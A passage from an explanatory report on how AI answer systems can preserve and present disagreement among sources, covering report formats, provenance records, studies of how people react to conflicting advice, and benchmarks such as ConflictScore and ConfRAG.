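A *dissent note* suits cases where a few sources disagree with a clear majority. With one lab on each side, the system has no basis for choosing which view is the answer and which is the dissent. Suppose instead that nine labs report 0.1 and one reports 0.9. The average is 0.18, below the manager's threshold of about 0.29, so a manager who saw only the score would ship the batch at an expected cost of 18. If the manager gives the lone lab one chance in ten of being right, auditing first would have an expected cost of 14.4, including the fee. The dissent is therefore worth mentioning even though it is probably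 wrong. A good note would also give the lone lab's reason, for instance that it was the only one to sample the pallets nearest the door.

The formats can be combined. For two labs, a sentence with both numbers can replace a plot. For fifty sources, a plot with a short table of the main positions is probably best, and a dissent note can explain any outlier that matters.

### What the three approaches contribute

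The methods for combining sources produce different raw material for the page. These are their results for the two labs, beside the results when both labs report 0.5:

| Method | Labs report 0.9 and 0.1 | Both labs report 0.5 | Where the disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian fusion, equal-weight average | 0.5 | 0.5 | nowhere |
| Set of the sources' probabilities | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | in the two values |
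| Evidence theory, Dempster's rule | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.5 | in K (0.64), which the rule discards |
| Evidence theory, Yager's rule | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.25 to 0.75 | in the wide range, which looks like ignorance |
| Analysis of Competing Hypotheses | tie at −2 | tie at 0 | in the rows of the table |

Read alone, every method's headline result except the set of probabilities would mislead a manager. But the report can still use part of each of the other methods. Bayesian fusion provides a pooled probability for a manager who has to act at once. In evidence theory, each lab states how much of its evidence is undecided, and the report should include Lab A's 20% chance that its test failed. The table from the structured technique lists the possible explanations and the evidence that would distinguish them.

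### A model report

Here is how a system might report the split case. It has found eleven pages, one with Lab A's result and ten that repeat Lab B's.

> I recommend not shipping this batch yet, because the two labs that tested it contradict each other and an audit of the labs is worth its cost. Lab A's test gives a 0.9 probability of contamination, and one page reports it. Lab B's test gives a probability of 0.1, and ten pages report it, but all ten copy Lab B's press release, so each result has only one independent source. We don't know why the labs differ. One test may have failed, or the labs may have sampled different pallets, and neither lab has published its sampling records. An audit of both labs' samples and instruments, starting with the sampling records, would settle the disagreement. If it supports Lab A, the batch should be held, and if it supports Lab B, the batch should ship.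 If both labs are right about different pallets, the ones Lab A sampled should be held and the rest tested. If there is no time for an audit, I recommend holding the batch. Neither lab has a track record, so I weight them equally, which gives a pooled probability of contamination of 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. Holding is better than shipping unless Lab A's weight is below about 23%.

The report opens with the recommended action, as Directive 203 would require. The positions come before the pooled figure so that the manager doesn't mistake 0.5 for a finding. Equal weights are an assumption, so the last line shows how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the advice. This is more useful to the manager than a general warning about uncertainty.

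The system can enter "Not known" as the reason for a disagreement. A language model can easily produce a plausible explanation for any conflict, and entering a guess as the reason could misdirect the audit. The system should list possible explanations as possibilities and claim a cause only when a source supports it.

The same template gives different reports in the other cases. If both labs had reported 0.5, the report would be "Hold this batch. Both labs put the chance of contamination at 0.5, so auditing them is unlikely to help." For an untested batch, it would be "Nobody has tested this batch, so there is no basis for a probability. Order a test."

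### The record behind the report

Many systems divide the work among several models. One searches, another summarises what the search found, and another writes the answer. Each hand-off is a chance to lose the disagreement, much as the public version of the Iraq estimate lost the dissents in the classified one. To write the model report, the last model needs a record for every claim with at least five fields:

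| Field | Lab A's report | Lab B's press release | A news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.9 chance that the batch is contaminated | 0.1 chance that the batch is contaminated | 0.1 chance that the batch is contaminated |
| Source | Lab A | Lab B | a news site |
| Stance on contamination | for | against | against |
| Date | tested 3 March | tested 4 March | published 6 March |
| Origin | its own test | its own test | Lab B's press release |

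The *claim* should keep the original number and the batch it refers to. If a summarising model turns 0.9 into "may be contaminated", no later model can recover the figure. The *source* lets the manager discard results from a lab with a broken instrument. Without the *stance*, a page can be cited in support of a sentence it contradicts. The *date* should include both the test date and the publication date, because a new article can repeat an old result. The *origin* prevents ten copies of one result from being counted as ten tests.

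A report must also include the number of independent sources behind each figure. Suppose Lab A and a third lab both report 0.9, while Lab B reports 0.1. One model averages the first two and passes on only "0.9". The next model averages that with Lab B's 0.1 and gets 0.5. The average of all three labs is 0.63, but the second model couldn't calculate it without being told that the 0.9 came from two labs.

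A workable rule is to let later models add and link records but not rewrite or delete them. If a model decides a source is unreliable, it should add that judgement and its reason to the record. The manager or another model can then reverse the decision.

Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea at Amazon in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. Before any search, a language model labelled each document with its topic, the opinion expressed, the opinion's intensity, the type of evidence and some facts about the author. Documents that covered several topics became several records, so that an opinion about fees didn't get mixed up with one about shipping.

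On forums for online sellers, five people compared this system's labelled answers with ordinary ones without knowing which was which, and preferred the labelled ones 79.2% of the time. The mix of positive and negative opinions in the search results was also 18% to 48% closer to the mix in the whole collection, depending on the dataset. However, the search results covered a smaller share of the business-size categories, 68.1% on average, down from 78.3%.

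Agrawal and colleagues also have a different goal from the manager's. They want the answer to mirror the spread of opinion in the collection, which is right for a question such as what sellers think of a new fee. For the batch of food, the collection contains ten pages for Lab B and one for Lab A, so an answer that mirrored it would repeat the copying error. A system should reproduce the distribution of opinions only when the question is about opinions. For a question of fact, it should weigh the independent evidence, regardless of how many pages repeat it.

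### Products that compare several models

Some commercial systems now show disagreement among models. In February 2026 the answer engine Perplexity launched Model Council, which sends one question to three models at once. AiNews' *Perplexity Launches "Model Council" to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 among the models at launch. According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), a separate model then reviews the three answers, deals with conflicts, and writes one answer that shows where the models agreed and where they differed.

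This improves on a single answer with a single score, but users should be careful not to read too much into agreement among the models. Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*, a launch listing, promises "a higher-confidence answer". Agreement among three models justifies that extra confidence only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and models with similar training often make the same ones. They may also read the same pages. If all three fetch copies of Lab B's press release and miss Lab A's report, they will agree that the batch is clean based on only one test.

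Agreement among models is also different from agreement among sources. Three models might all correctly report that the labs disagree, and the display would then show agreement even though the sources conflict. A comparison of models therefore needs to list the independent sources underneath. The model that writes the combined answer may also lose some of the disagreement, so users should be able to open the original answers.

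### Avoiding false balance

A system that always presents two sides will sometimes invent one. The following rules reduce the risk of false balance without hiding real dissent.

1. Order positions by the independent evidence behind them, and print the number of sources. If nine labs found no contamination and one did, "labs disagree" is true but badly misleading.
2. Include a position only if it rests on evidence or an argument about the claim itself. A blog post that calls the batch safe without a test or a reason isn't a third opinion beside the two labs.
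3. Make an exception when ignoring a weak view could be very costly, and explain the exception. The IPCC guidance similarly reserves findings with low confidence for areas of major concern, and asks authors to explain carefully why they present them.
4. Name the sources. "Some experts" can make one person sound like a movement, and "most analysts" can make an agency sound like a few individuals.
5. Separate disputes about facts from disputes about what to do. Two advisers may both accept a 0.3 chance of contamination and give opposite advice because one of them worries more about waste. Another test wouldn't settle that argument.

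A report should usually give each view space in proportion to its support, but a minority view sometimes needs more. The one lab in ten that disagrees may need more words than the other nine together, because its reason is new to the manager, while the other nine found nothing, which can be reported briefly. The report should show the balance of evidence by stating its conclusion and how many sources hold each view, since the length of each passage may not reflect that balance.

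### When to report no disagreement

Apparent conflicts often come only from wording, different questions or outdated figures. In those cases, the system should simply give the answer. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as fact, without a rating, when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming. Adding a paragraph of doubt to such a finding would make a report less accurate.

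Small numerical differences are harder to judge, because sources can fall on opposite sides of the manager's threshold even when their disagreement isn't worth resolving. Suppose Lab A reports 0.31 and Lab B reports 0.27. The manager would hold the batch based on Lab A's figure alone, but ship it based on Lab B's. Finding out for free which lab was right would lower the expected cost only from 28.4 to 27.3, so an audit that costs 5 isn't worth buying. The system can report "about 0.29 according to both labs" and leave the exact figures in the record.

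Sources can also disagree widely without affecting the decision. Reports of 0.9 and 0.6 are far apart, but both favour holding the batch. The system doesn't need to interrupt a manager who only has to choose between shipping and holding. It should still keep both figures available, because someone else may have different costs or options. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside, for example, would care a great deal about the gap.

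When the system reports agreement, it should state how many independent sources agree and where it looked. "Three labs tested this batch separately, and all put the chance of contamination below 0.05" is more informative than "No disagreement found", which could also describe a search that returned a single page. The search may also have missed opposing views. Agrawal and colleagues cite a benchmark of search systems in which the results covered every perspective on a question in only 40% of cases.

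## How readers react when they are shown disagreement

Even a clear report of a disagreement may do little to help the quality manager, who might ignore it, lose faith in both labs, or believe whichever lab sounds more certain. Researchers have studied these reactions since at least the 1990s, first with human advisers and more recently with AI.

### Insurers with conflicting advisers

*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) is one of the closest tests of the manager's situation. It gave a hypothetical task to 80 employees of US insurance companies, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries. They imagined insuring 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with $100,000 in claims for each severely damaged home. In the scenario, two modelling firms had estimated the yearly risk to a home.

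In one version, both firms put the risk at 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one firm confidently estimated 0.5% and the other 2%. Each insurer saw all three versions, each with a different hazard, and gave the lowest premium they would charge, excluding administrative costs. The table shows the average one-year premiums. (They are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.)

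| Hazard | Agreed 1% | Shared range | Split | Split compared with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 | 8.5% higher, not significant |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 | 13.9% higher, not significant |
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 | 8.3% lower, significant (p = 0.049) |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 | 4.5% higher, not significant (p = 0.45) |

Insurers charged significantly more when there was no agreed figure: 25% more for a shared range and 30% more for a split. The researchers had also predicted that insurers would charge more for a split than for a range, but the only significant difference was for fire, where insurers charged less for a split. That result was barely significant for one-year contracts but stronger for 20-year contracts, where premiums were 29.4% lower for a split (p = 0.013).

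Even the 25% increase may not show a dislike of uncertainty. Someone who takes the mean of 0.5% and 2% gets 1.25%, which raises the expected claims per home from $1,000 to $1,250, enough by itself to produce a 25% increase. The researchers checked for this but miscalculated the expected claims as $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, the mean premium exceeds expected claims by about $860 for the range, $820 for the split and $630 for the agreed figure. Some aversion to uncertainty may remain, but less than the paper reports.

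### Do readers blame the advisers?

The researchers expected a split to cost more because of whom insurers would blame. If two firms give different figures, at least one must be wrong, so a reader may conclude that it is incompetent. If both give the same range, the reader may conclude that the question is hard. To test this, the researchers asked the insurers whether at least one firm had failed to do its work well, and whether estimating the risk was highly difficult. These are the shares who agreed:

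| Hazard | Statement | Agreed 1% | Shared range | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | A firm did poor work | 15% | 17% | 44% |
| Fire | The task is very difficult | 38% | 69% | 68% |
| Flood | A firm did poor work | 4% | 23% | 17% |
| Flood | The task is very difficult | 8% | 85% | 100% |
| Hurricane | A firm did poor work | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| Hurricane | The task is very difficult | 83% | 92% | 81% |

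When firms gave different figures, insurers blamed a firm only if the risk was fire. Insurers have long records of house fires, so they probably expected competent firms to agree. When the firms did agree, only 15% of insurers found anything unusual about the figure for fire, but 52% did for hurricanes, where different climate models give different results.

Blame doesn't explain the premiums, however. The researchers thought that insurers who doubted the firms might give more weight to the higher estimate and charge more. But insurers blamed a firm for the split only in the case of fire, which was also the only hazard for which they charged less for a split than for a range.

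A manager probably expects two labs that test the same food to agree, much as the insurers expected agreement about fire. If the labs' results differ because they sampled different pallets, the manager may wrongly assume that one lab is incompetent. This is another reason for a report to list the possible causes of a disagreement.

### Is a split worse than a shared range?

The idea that people particularly dislike disagreement comes from Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999). In three studies, people generally preferred two sources that gave the same vague message to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other. They also found the contradictory sources less credible. Smithson suggests that contradiction makes people suspicious and forces them to disagree with somebody.

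However, the preference was strong only when the possible outcome was good. When it was bad, people were almost evenly divided, and when a bad outcome was likely, they preferred the contradictory sources, perhaps because one of them still offered some hope. The manager is worried about a bad outcome, so they may mind contradictory sources no more than a range.

*Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries and found evidence of conflict aversion. The actuaries charged significantly more when estimates conflicted than when estimates were imprecise. A later US experiment did not clearly repeat this result.

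*Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) found the opposite preference among 61 engineering students in Paris. Using imaginary money, the students compared a risk of losing €1,000 with a smaller, certain loss. They considered a known 10% risk as bad as losing €146 for sure. The equivalent loss was €221 when two experts both gave a range of 0 to 20%, and €102 when one expert put the risk at 0 and the other at 20%.

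Baillon and colleagues think the students gave extra weight to the expert who was certain. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 61 students in Rotterdam for direct estimates when one expert gave 80% and the other 100%. The average was 91%, just above the midpoint of 90%. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, so extra weight for certainty may be only part of the explanation.

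If the explanation is right, wording could change the manager's decision. Suppose the system reports Lab B's 0.1 as "the batch is clean" but Lab A's 0.9 as a probability. Lab B would then sound more certain than it was, and the manager might lean towards shipping.

Results may also differ because of how researchers ask the question. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people treated splits and ranges alike when they compared either with a certain outcome, but overwhelmingly avoided the split when they had to choose directly between it and an equivalent range.

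A manager normally reads one report at a time, so the first of those results is more relevant. It suggests a problem other than distrust. The manager may read "0.9 and 0.1" as "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9" and so miss the reason to audit the labs. A report should therefore state in words that the labs disagree, even if it also prints both figures.

### AI answers that contradict themselves

Researchers who study AI advice distinguish *over-reliance* (accepting wrong answers) from *under-reliance* (rejecting right ones). A good display reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

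*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a clear benefit from visible contradictions. In the study, 308 US adults saw difficult factual questions with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of the wrong answers contained contradictions. For example, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

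Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally rather than through random assignment. They appeared in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations and in none of the right ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether a contradiction would also make people reject a right answer.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports similar findings. Agreement with Theta fell from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for inconsistent ones. Among participants who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines, it fell to 57%.

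Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested both right and wrong answers. They asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave an initial answer, then read one, two or three AI-written passages that named either the United Kingdom (correct) or Germany (incorrect). The table shows how many people who had started with a different answer switched to the one that most of their passages gave:

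| Situation | One passage, or several that agreed | Three passages, split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| AI's majority answer was right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| AI's majority answer was wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people harder to persuade, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups were small, so a modest difference between the two cases could easily have gone unnoticed.

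Lee and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for factors such as the share of correct passages, contradictions raised readers' comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations and lowered their ratings of the AI's ability by 0.16. The comprehension benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. Some participants wrote that the contradiction had made them stop and compare the passages.

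### Second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that disagreement can cause needless distrust. In two experiments, 428 and 516 participants used an AI model's help to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some always saw a second opinion as well.

Second opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, especially when they often disagreed with the AI. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, and people took longer to decide. It made little difference whether people were told the second opinion came from another person or another AI. The main problem was that second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was right.

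In a third experiment, with 336 participants, people could ask for a second opinion. This option didn't increase decision time. Among those who asked, over-reliance on the AI sometimes fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often. Because people chose whether to ask, this evidence is weaker than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

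### The influence of visible agreement

A display that shows when sources disagree also shows when they agree, and agreement can be very persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw what the photographs and the specifications each suggested.

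The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When people saw that the assessments agreed, they followed the AI's advice more often, even when it was wrong. When they saw a disagreement, their decisions didn't change. Ignoring the disagreement was reasonable here because the AI was no less reliable when the assessments disagreed, but trusting it more when they agreed was a mistake.

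Agreement is often better evidence than that. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with two AI agents. When the agents agreed, the teams changed their answers more readily and were more accurate. But as with the labs, agreement is weaker evidence when the sources aren't independent.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers in experiments with 348 crowd workers. The workers predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people would want a second date. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. Panels of three improved accuracy compared with a single adviser, but panels of five brought no further gain.

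When a panel agreed strongly, people relied on it too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. But wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding when to follow the advice. Agreement varied naturally from case to case, so some of these differences could come from the cases themselves. The results still support grouping fifty sources into a few positions over listing fifty separate answers.

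Showing alternatives from a single model may not be enough to correct its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's top two answers to questions in a low-confidence set. When the model was right, they were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than people who had no help. When it was wrong, they were 5.3 points more accurate, which was not a statistically significant difference.

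### False balance

Readers can also misjudge how much experts disagree, even when a report correctly states how many experts take each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side.

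People who read the paired comments perceived less agreement among the experts overall. They were also worse at distinguishing issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. On the high-consensus issues, they were less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

A report that gives nine labs' results and one lab's dissent in two paragraphs of equal size can make the labs seem more evenly split than they are. Adding "nine labs" and "one lab" at the top may not fully correct that impression. Repeating the count inside the dissent note might help, as might including the dissenting lab's reason without a matching quotation from the majority, but Koehler's experiments didn't test either remedy.

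### Correction or needless distrust?

Visible disagreement usually makes people rely less on AI, but it doesn't consistently help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether relying less improves their decisions depends partly on how often the AI is right.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a warning about contradictions made people reject an extra 13.6% of wrong answers. Suppose it has the same effect on questions with two possible answers, and people accept as many of the AI's right answers as before. Accuracy then rises by 6.8 percentage points if the AI is right half the time, but by less than 1.4 points if it is right 90% of the time. In the second case, rejecting 1.5% more of the right answers would cancel the benefit.

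A system can improve the balance by highlighting only disagreements that suggest a real problem. Mishra and colleagues similarly recommend showing separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the system's reliability. But if the system showed sources only when they conflicted, the manager couldn't check apparent agreement, so the full record should remain available.

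Extra time is sometimes useful. When Kim and colleagues added source links to answers that had no explanations, people spent about 30 seconds longer on wrong answers and about 11 seconds longer on right ones. They also accepted fewer wrong answers (68.2% instead of 78.2%) and more right ones (73.4% instead of 67.2%). The links mostly led to accurate pages, so links to poor sources might not help.

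However, 189 of the 308 participants in the same experiment didn't open a single link to the sources. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that one detailed uncertainty display, which rated individual relations in an AI's answer, made people less likely to open links or search the web. They relied on the AI's own account of its uncertainty instead. A detailed description of a disagreement could have the same effect on a manager, who might feel that the system had already done the checking.

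There is less evidence that people read selectively to support what they already believe. Some participants in the study by Lee and colleagues wrote that they chose the passage that matched their earlier answer or prior knowledge, while others wrote that they chose the one that seemed more logical or fluent. These comments show that selective reading happens, but not how often.

Most of these experiments also leave out the manager's best option, which is to order an audit instead of guessing. Participants had to accept or reject an answer, so seeing a disagreement could help them only if they guessed correctly which side was right. The optional second opinions that Lu and colleagues tested come closest to an audit, but they were only more opinions about the same film review.

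### Who has been tested

The insurance studies tested professionals, but the advice came from human experts. The AI experiments mostly tested members of the public recruited online, who answered trivia questions, classified film reviews or made predictions about strangers. None of the experiments here tested people whose job is to oversee AI systems. Those people might be better at interpreting disagreement, or might see so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

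*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed 299 US users about how language models should handle conflicting sources, and concluded that its proposed standards reflect what users care about. Mishra and colleagues also cite practitioners who work with AI diagnostic systems and have asked to see what each type of data suggests. But people who want this information may still use it badly, as the car-price experiment shows.

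In a more useful experiment, working quality managers would read reports on split, even-chance and untested batches and decide whether to ship, hold, test or audit each one. Researchers could then compare the report formats by the cost of the managers' decisions, including their reading time.

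## Testing whether a system kept the disagreement

Experiments with working managers are slow and expensive, so developers mostly test a system by comparing its answers with its source documents. The usual test is a factuality check, which can't detect when an answer leaves out a disagreement among the sources. FActScore, for example, splits an answer into short claims and calculates the share that the documents support. Liu and colleagues, who developed ConflictScore, point out that FActScore treats all the documents as a single source, so a claim can pass if any one of them supports it, even if others contradict it.

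Suppose a system reads both labs' reports and writes "The batch is clean." That answer gets a perfect score because Lab B's report supports it. "The batch is contaminated" would also get a perfect score, because Lab A's report supports it. The check can catch a claim that neither lab made, but it can't catch an answer that leaves out one lab's finding.

### How ConflictScore works

ConflictScore checks each claim against each document separately:

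1. A language model splits the answer into short claims.
2. For each claim, a model labels every document as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. A program calculates two figures from the labels.

One figure is the share of claims that are *contested*, meaning that at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it. The other is the average, over all the claims, of

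contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better on both measures. In the paper's worked example, an answer makes six claims, and each has at least one supporting document, so FActScore would give the answer a perfect 1.0. But other documents contradict four of the six claims, so the share of contested claims is 4/6, or 0.67. The average share of contradicting documents is 0.38 across all six claims and about 0.57 across the four contested ones.

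For the two labs, "The batch is clean" is a contested claim with a ratio of 0.5. If the system fetches the ten copies of Lab B's press release instead of the original, the ratio falls to 1/11, or 0.09, while the ratio for "The batch is contaminated" rises to 0.91. A system could therefore improve its score by siding with the lab whose press release appears on more pages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ConflictScore treats all documents equally, so developers should group pages by origin before using it.

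An answer can avoid a bad score by describing both sides, because a document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it. Both labs' reports partly support "Lab A found contamination likely, but Lab B found it unlikely", so that claim isn't contested. But if the model splits the sentence into "contamination is likely" and "contamination is unlikely", both claims are contested, and the balanced answer scores as badly as a one-sided one.

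An answer can also score perfectly by avoiding the subject. "Two labs tested the batch" is true and uncontested, but useless to the manager.

### How well it detects conflicts

To test the labelling step, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from existing datasets. It has 2,293 examples, each with a claim and several documents, and 1,280 of the examples contain a conflict. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, 98% of the conflicts it reported were real, and it found 90% of all the conflicts, for an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well.

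These figures probably overstate how well the method avoids inventing conflicts. In 934 of the 1,013 examples without a conflict, the researchers combined a supporting document with two random documents about other questions, which a model can easily recognise as irrelevant. The other 79 examples came from web searches on controversial questions. Gemini reported a conflict that wasn't in the labels in 13 of them, GPT-5.4 Mini in 11 and Claude Haiku in 23.

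Some of the labels are also wrong. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 errors and blamed 28 on the dataset. In one, a passage about sports that applied to join the Olympics in 2008 was labeled as supporting the claim that surfing would be added. The model may be more accurate than its score suggests. However, they inspected only cases in which the model and the label differed, so they couldn't find cases in which the model matched a wrong label.

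### Asking for balance

Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. One prompt didn't mention conflict, another asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and the strictest gave detailed rules, such as naming the source of each claim. The table shows the share of contested claims in the reports.

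| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

Asking for balance barely helped, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's score worse. The models may have ignored the instructions. Or, as Liu and colleagues suggest, they may have followed them by writing "A reports X" and "B reports Y", and ConflictScore may have counted each as a one-sided claim. If so, the metric penalises the attribution that a manager needs. The experiment also had no settled questions, so it couldn't show whether the stricter prompts caused needless hedging.

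### Feeding the score back to the model

The labels may be more useful as a warning to the model than as a grade. In another experiment, four models answered two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, using ten Google results per question. When they answered again after seeing the conflicts ConflictScore found, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. A prompt that only encouraged careful use of evidence raised it by 0.3 to 1.9 points, so the conflict labels seem to help more than general advice does. But the second attempt may explain part of the difference.

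Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite benefited most from being shown that its sources conflicted. Among the questions with detected conflicts, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 Mini corrected 16 of 43 and changed 8 of 207 to wrong ones. Showing a model that its sources conflict can make it follow the majority. In one case, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only importing and selling chewing gum, but it changed its answer because several pages stated that chewing it was illegal too.

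This test graded only which option the model chose. It didn't measure whether a written answer would have told the reader about the conflict.

### Grouping pages by viewpoint

ConfRAG tests whether a model can organise a disagreement. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, collected 1,814 questions with an average of 9.58 web pages each. GPT-4o extracted each page's answer and reasons and grouped the pages by viewpoint, then people corrected the groups. The pages contradict each other on 57.2% of the questions. This matches the 57% that Pham Van and Tran cite for web queries, but Yuan, Kong and colleagues had filtered their questions for controversy, so their figure isn't a rate for ordinary searches.

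A model receives five of the pages and has to group them by viewpoint and state each group's answer and reasons. One question is whether people with a cold should avoid dairy. A page answers yes on the grounds that a milk protein increases mucus, while others answer no on the grounds that milk soothes a sore throat. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Grouping | Answers found | Reasons found |
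|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 |
| People | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 |

The models are old, and part of the gap between their scores and the human score comes from formatting. A grouping scores zero if it leaves out a page or uses one twice, and GPT-4.1 produced a valid grouping only 76% of the time. Counting only valid groupings, its average would be about 0.61, much closer to the human score.

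The other two scores depend on matching keywords, so a correct paraphrase can count as a miss. That may be why even people found only about half of the answers.

The models did better when pages contradicted each other than when they didn't. GPT-4.1's grouping score was 0.51 on questions with contradictory pages and 0.40 on the rest, perhaps because opposing answers are easier to separate than overlapping ones. More viewpoints made the task harder, and GPT-4.1's score for finding answers fell from 0.48 with two viewpoints to 0.32 with four.

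ConfRAG has a larger limitation as a test of lost disagreement. Its prompt gives the number of viewpoints, so a model told there are two doesn't have to detect that the pages differ. With the lab reports, detecting the difference is the step most likely to go wrong.

### A test that rewards choosing a side

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from medical research in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, with the opposite incentive to ConflictScore. It has 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. They tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The table shows the models' average results at identifying how the abstracts were related and, separately, at answering the question without being told that relationship.

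| How the abstracts are related | Questions | Relation identified | Answer passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,440 | 80.5% | 82.8% |
| Apparent conflict, explained by study conditions | 901 | 47.8% | 85.8% |
| Real conflict | 780 | 50.6% | 5.0% |
| Not enough evidence | 481 | 76.7% | 78.3% |

The models often underestimated conflicts. They wrongly attributed 34.9% of the real ones to differences in study conditions, and labelled 29.7% of the apparent ones as compatible. Missing an apparent conflict did little harm to the answers, because the questions specified the relevant condition, such as cell type.

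The 5.0% result doesn't mean that models hid 95% of the conflicts. When a question involved a real conflict, an answer passed only if it chose one main conclusion and mentioned the opposing evidence as a limitation. Under the grading instructions, an answer that declines to choose fails "even if scientifically defensible". An answer that reported both labs' results, gave no verdict on the batch and recommended an audit would fail.

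Zhang and colleagues have a good reason for the rule. Their reviewers kept only disputes in which they thought one conclusion was clearly better supported, for example by a randomised trial against preliminary findings. Presenting the conclusions as equally supported would be false balance. But the reference answers can be doubtful. In one case, the reference answer is that a gene variant increases the risk of colorectal cancer. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered that the variant reduces the risk, citing a meta-analysis among the supplied abstracts, and failed. A meta-analysis normally outweighs a single study, so its answer may have been right.

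Telling the models that a conflict was real and that they had to choose raised the pass rate from 5.0% to 15.1%. But the share of answers whose claims were supported by the abstracts fell from 75.2% to 71.4%, and the share that were internally consistent fell from 67.2% to 61.2%. Even with these instructions, the main conclusions matched the reference in only 4.1% to 33.9% of cases, depending on the model. An automated review attributed 69% of the mismatches to answers with no preferred conclusion.

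### Models that grade models

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded all these answers, although it was also one of the eight models tested and had produced the original labels that the reviewers checked. Zhang and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.6 Flash regrade 400 answers without seeing the first grades. The two models made the same pass-or-fail decision 88% of the time, but on real conflicts Gemini passed 19.4% of answers and DeepSeek passed 10.4%. Both pass rates support the conclusion that these questions are hard, but the exact rate depends heavily on the grader. Gemini was also one of the models tested, and two models can share a mistake that only a person would notice.

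A coarse scale can hide changes as well. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a model graded answers about settled science on a scale from 0 to 3 for false balance. The scores hardly moved when users expressed scepticism, but finer measures of wording showed that the models being tested did respond, mainly by asserting the scientific consensus more often.

### Methods designed for conflicting documents

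Some developers have changed how a system reads its documents to stop one source from obscuring another. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate copy of a language model. Each copy answers from its document alone. Another model, the aggregator, summarises the answers and explains which ones seem sound. The copies read the summary and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

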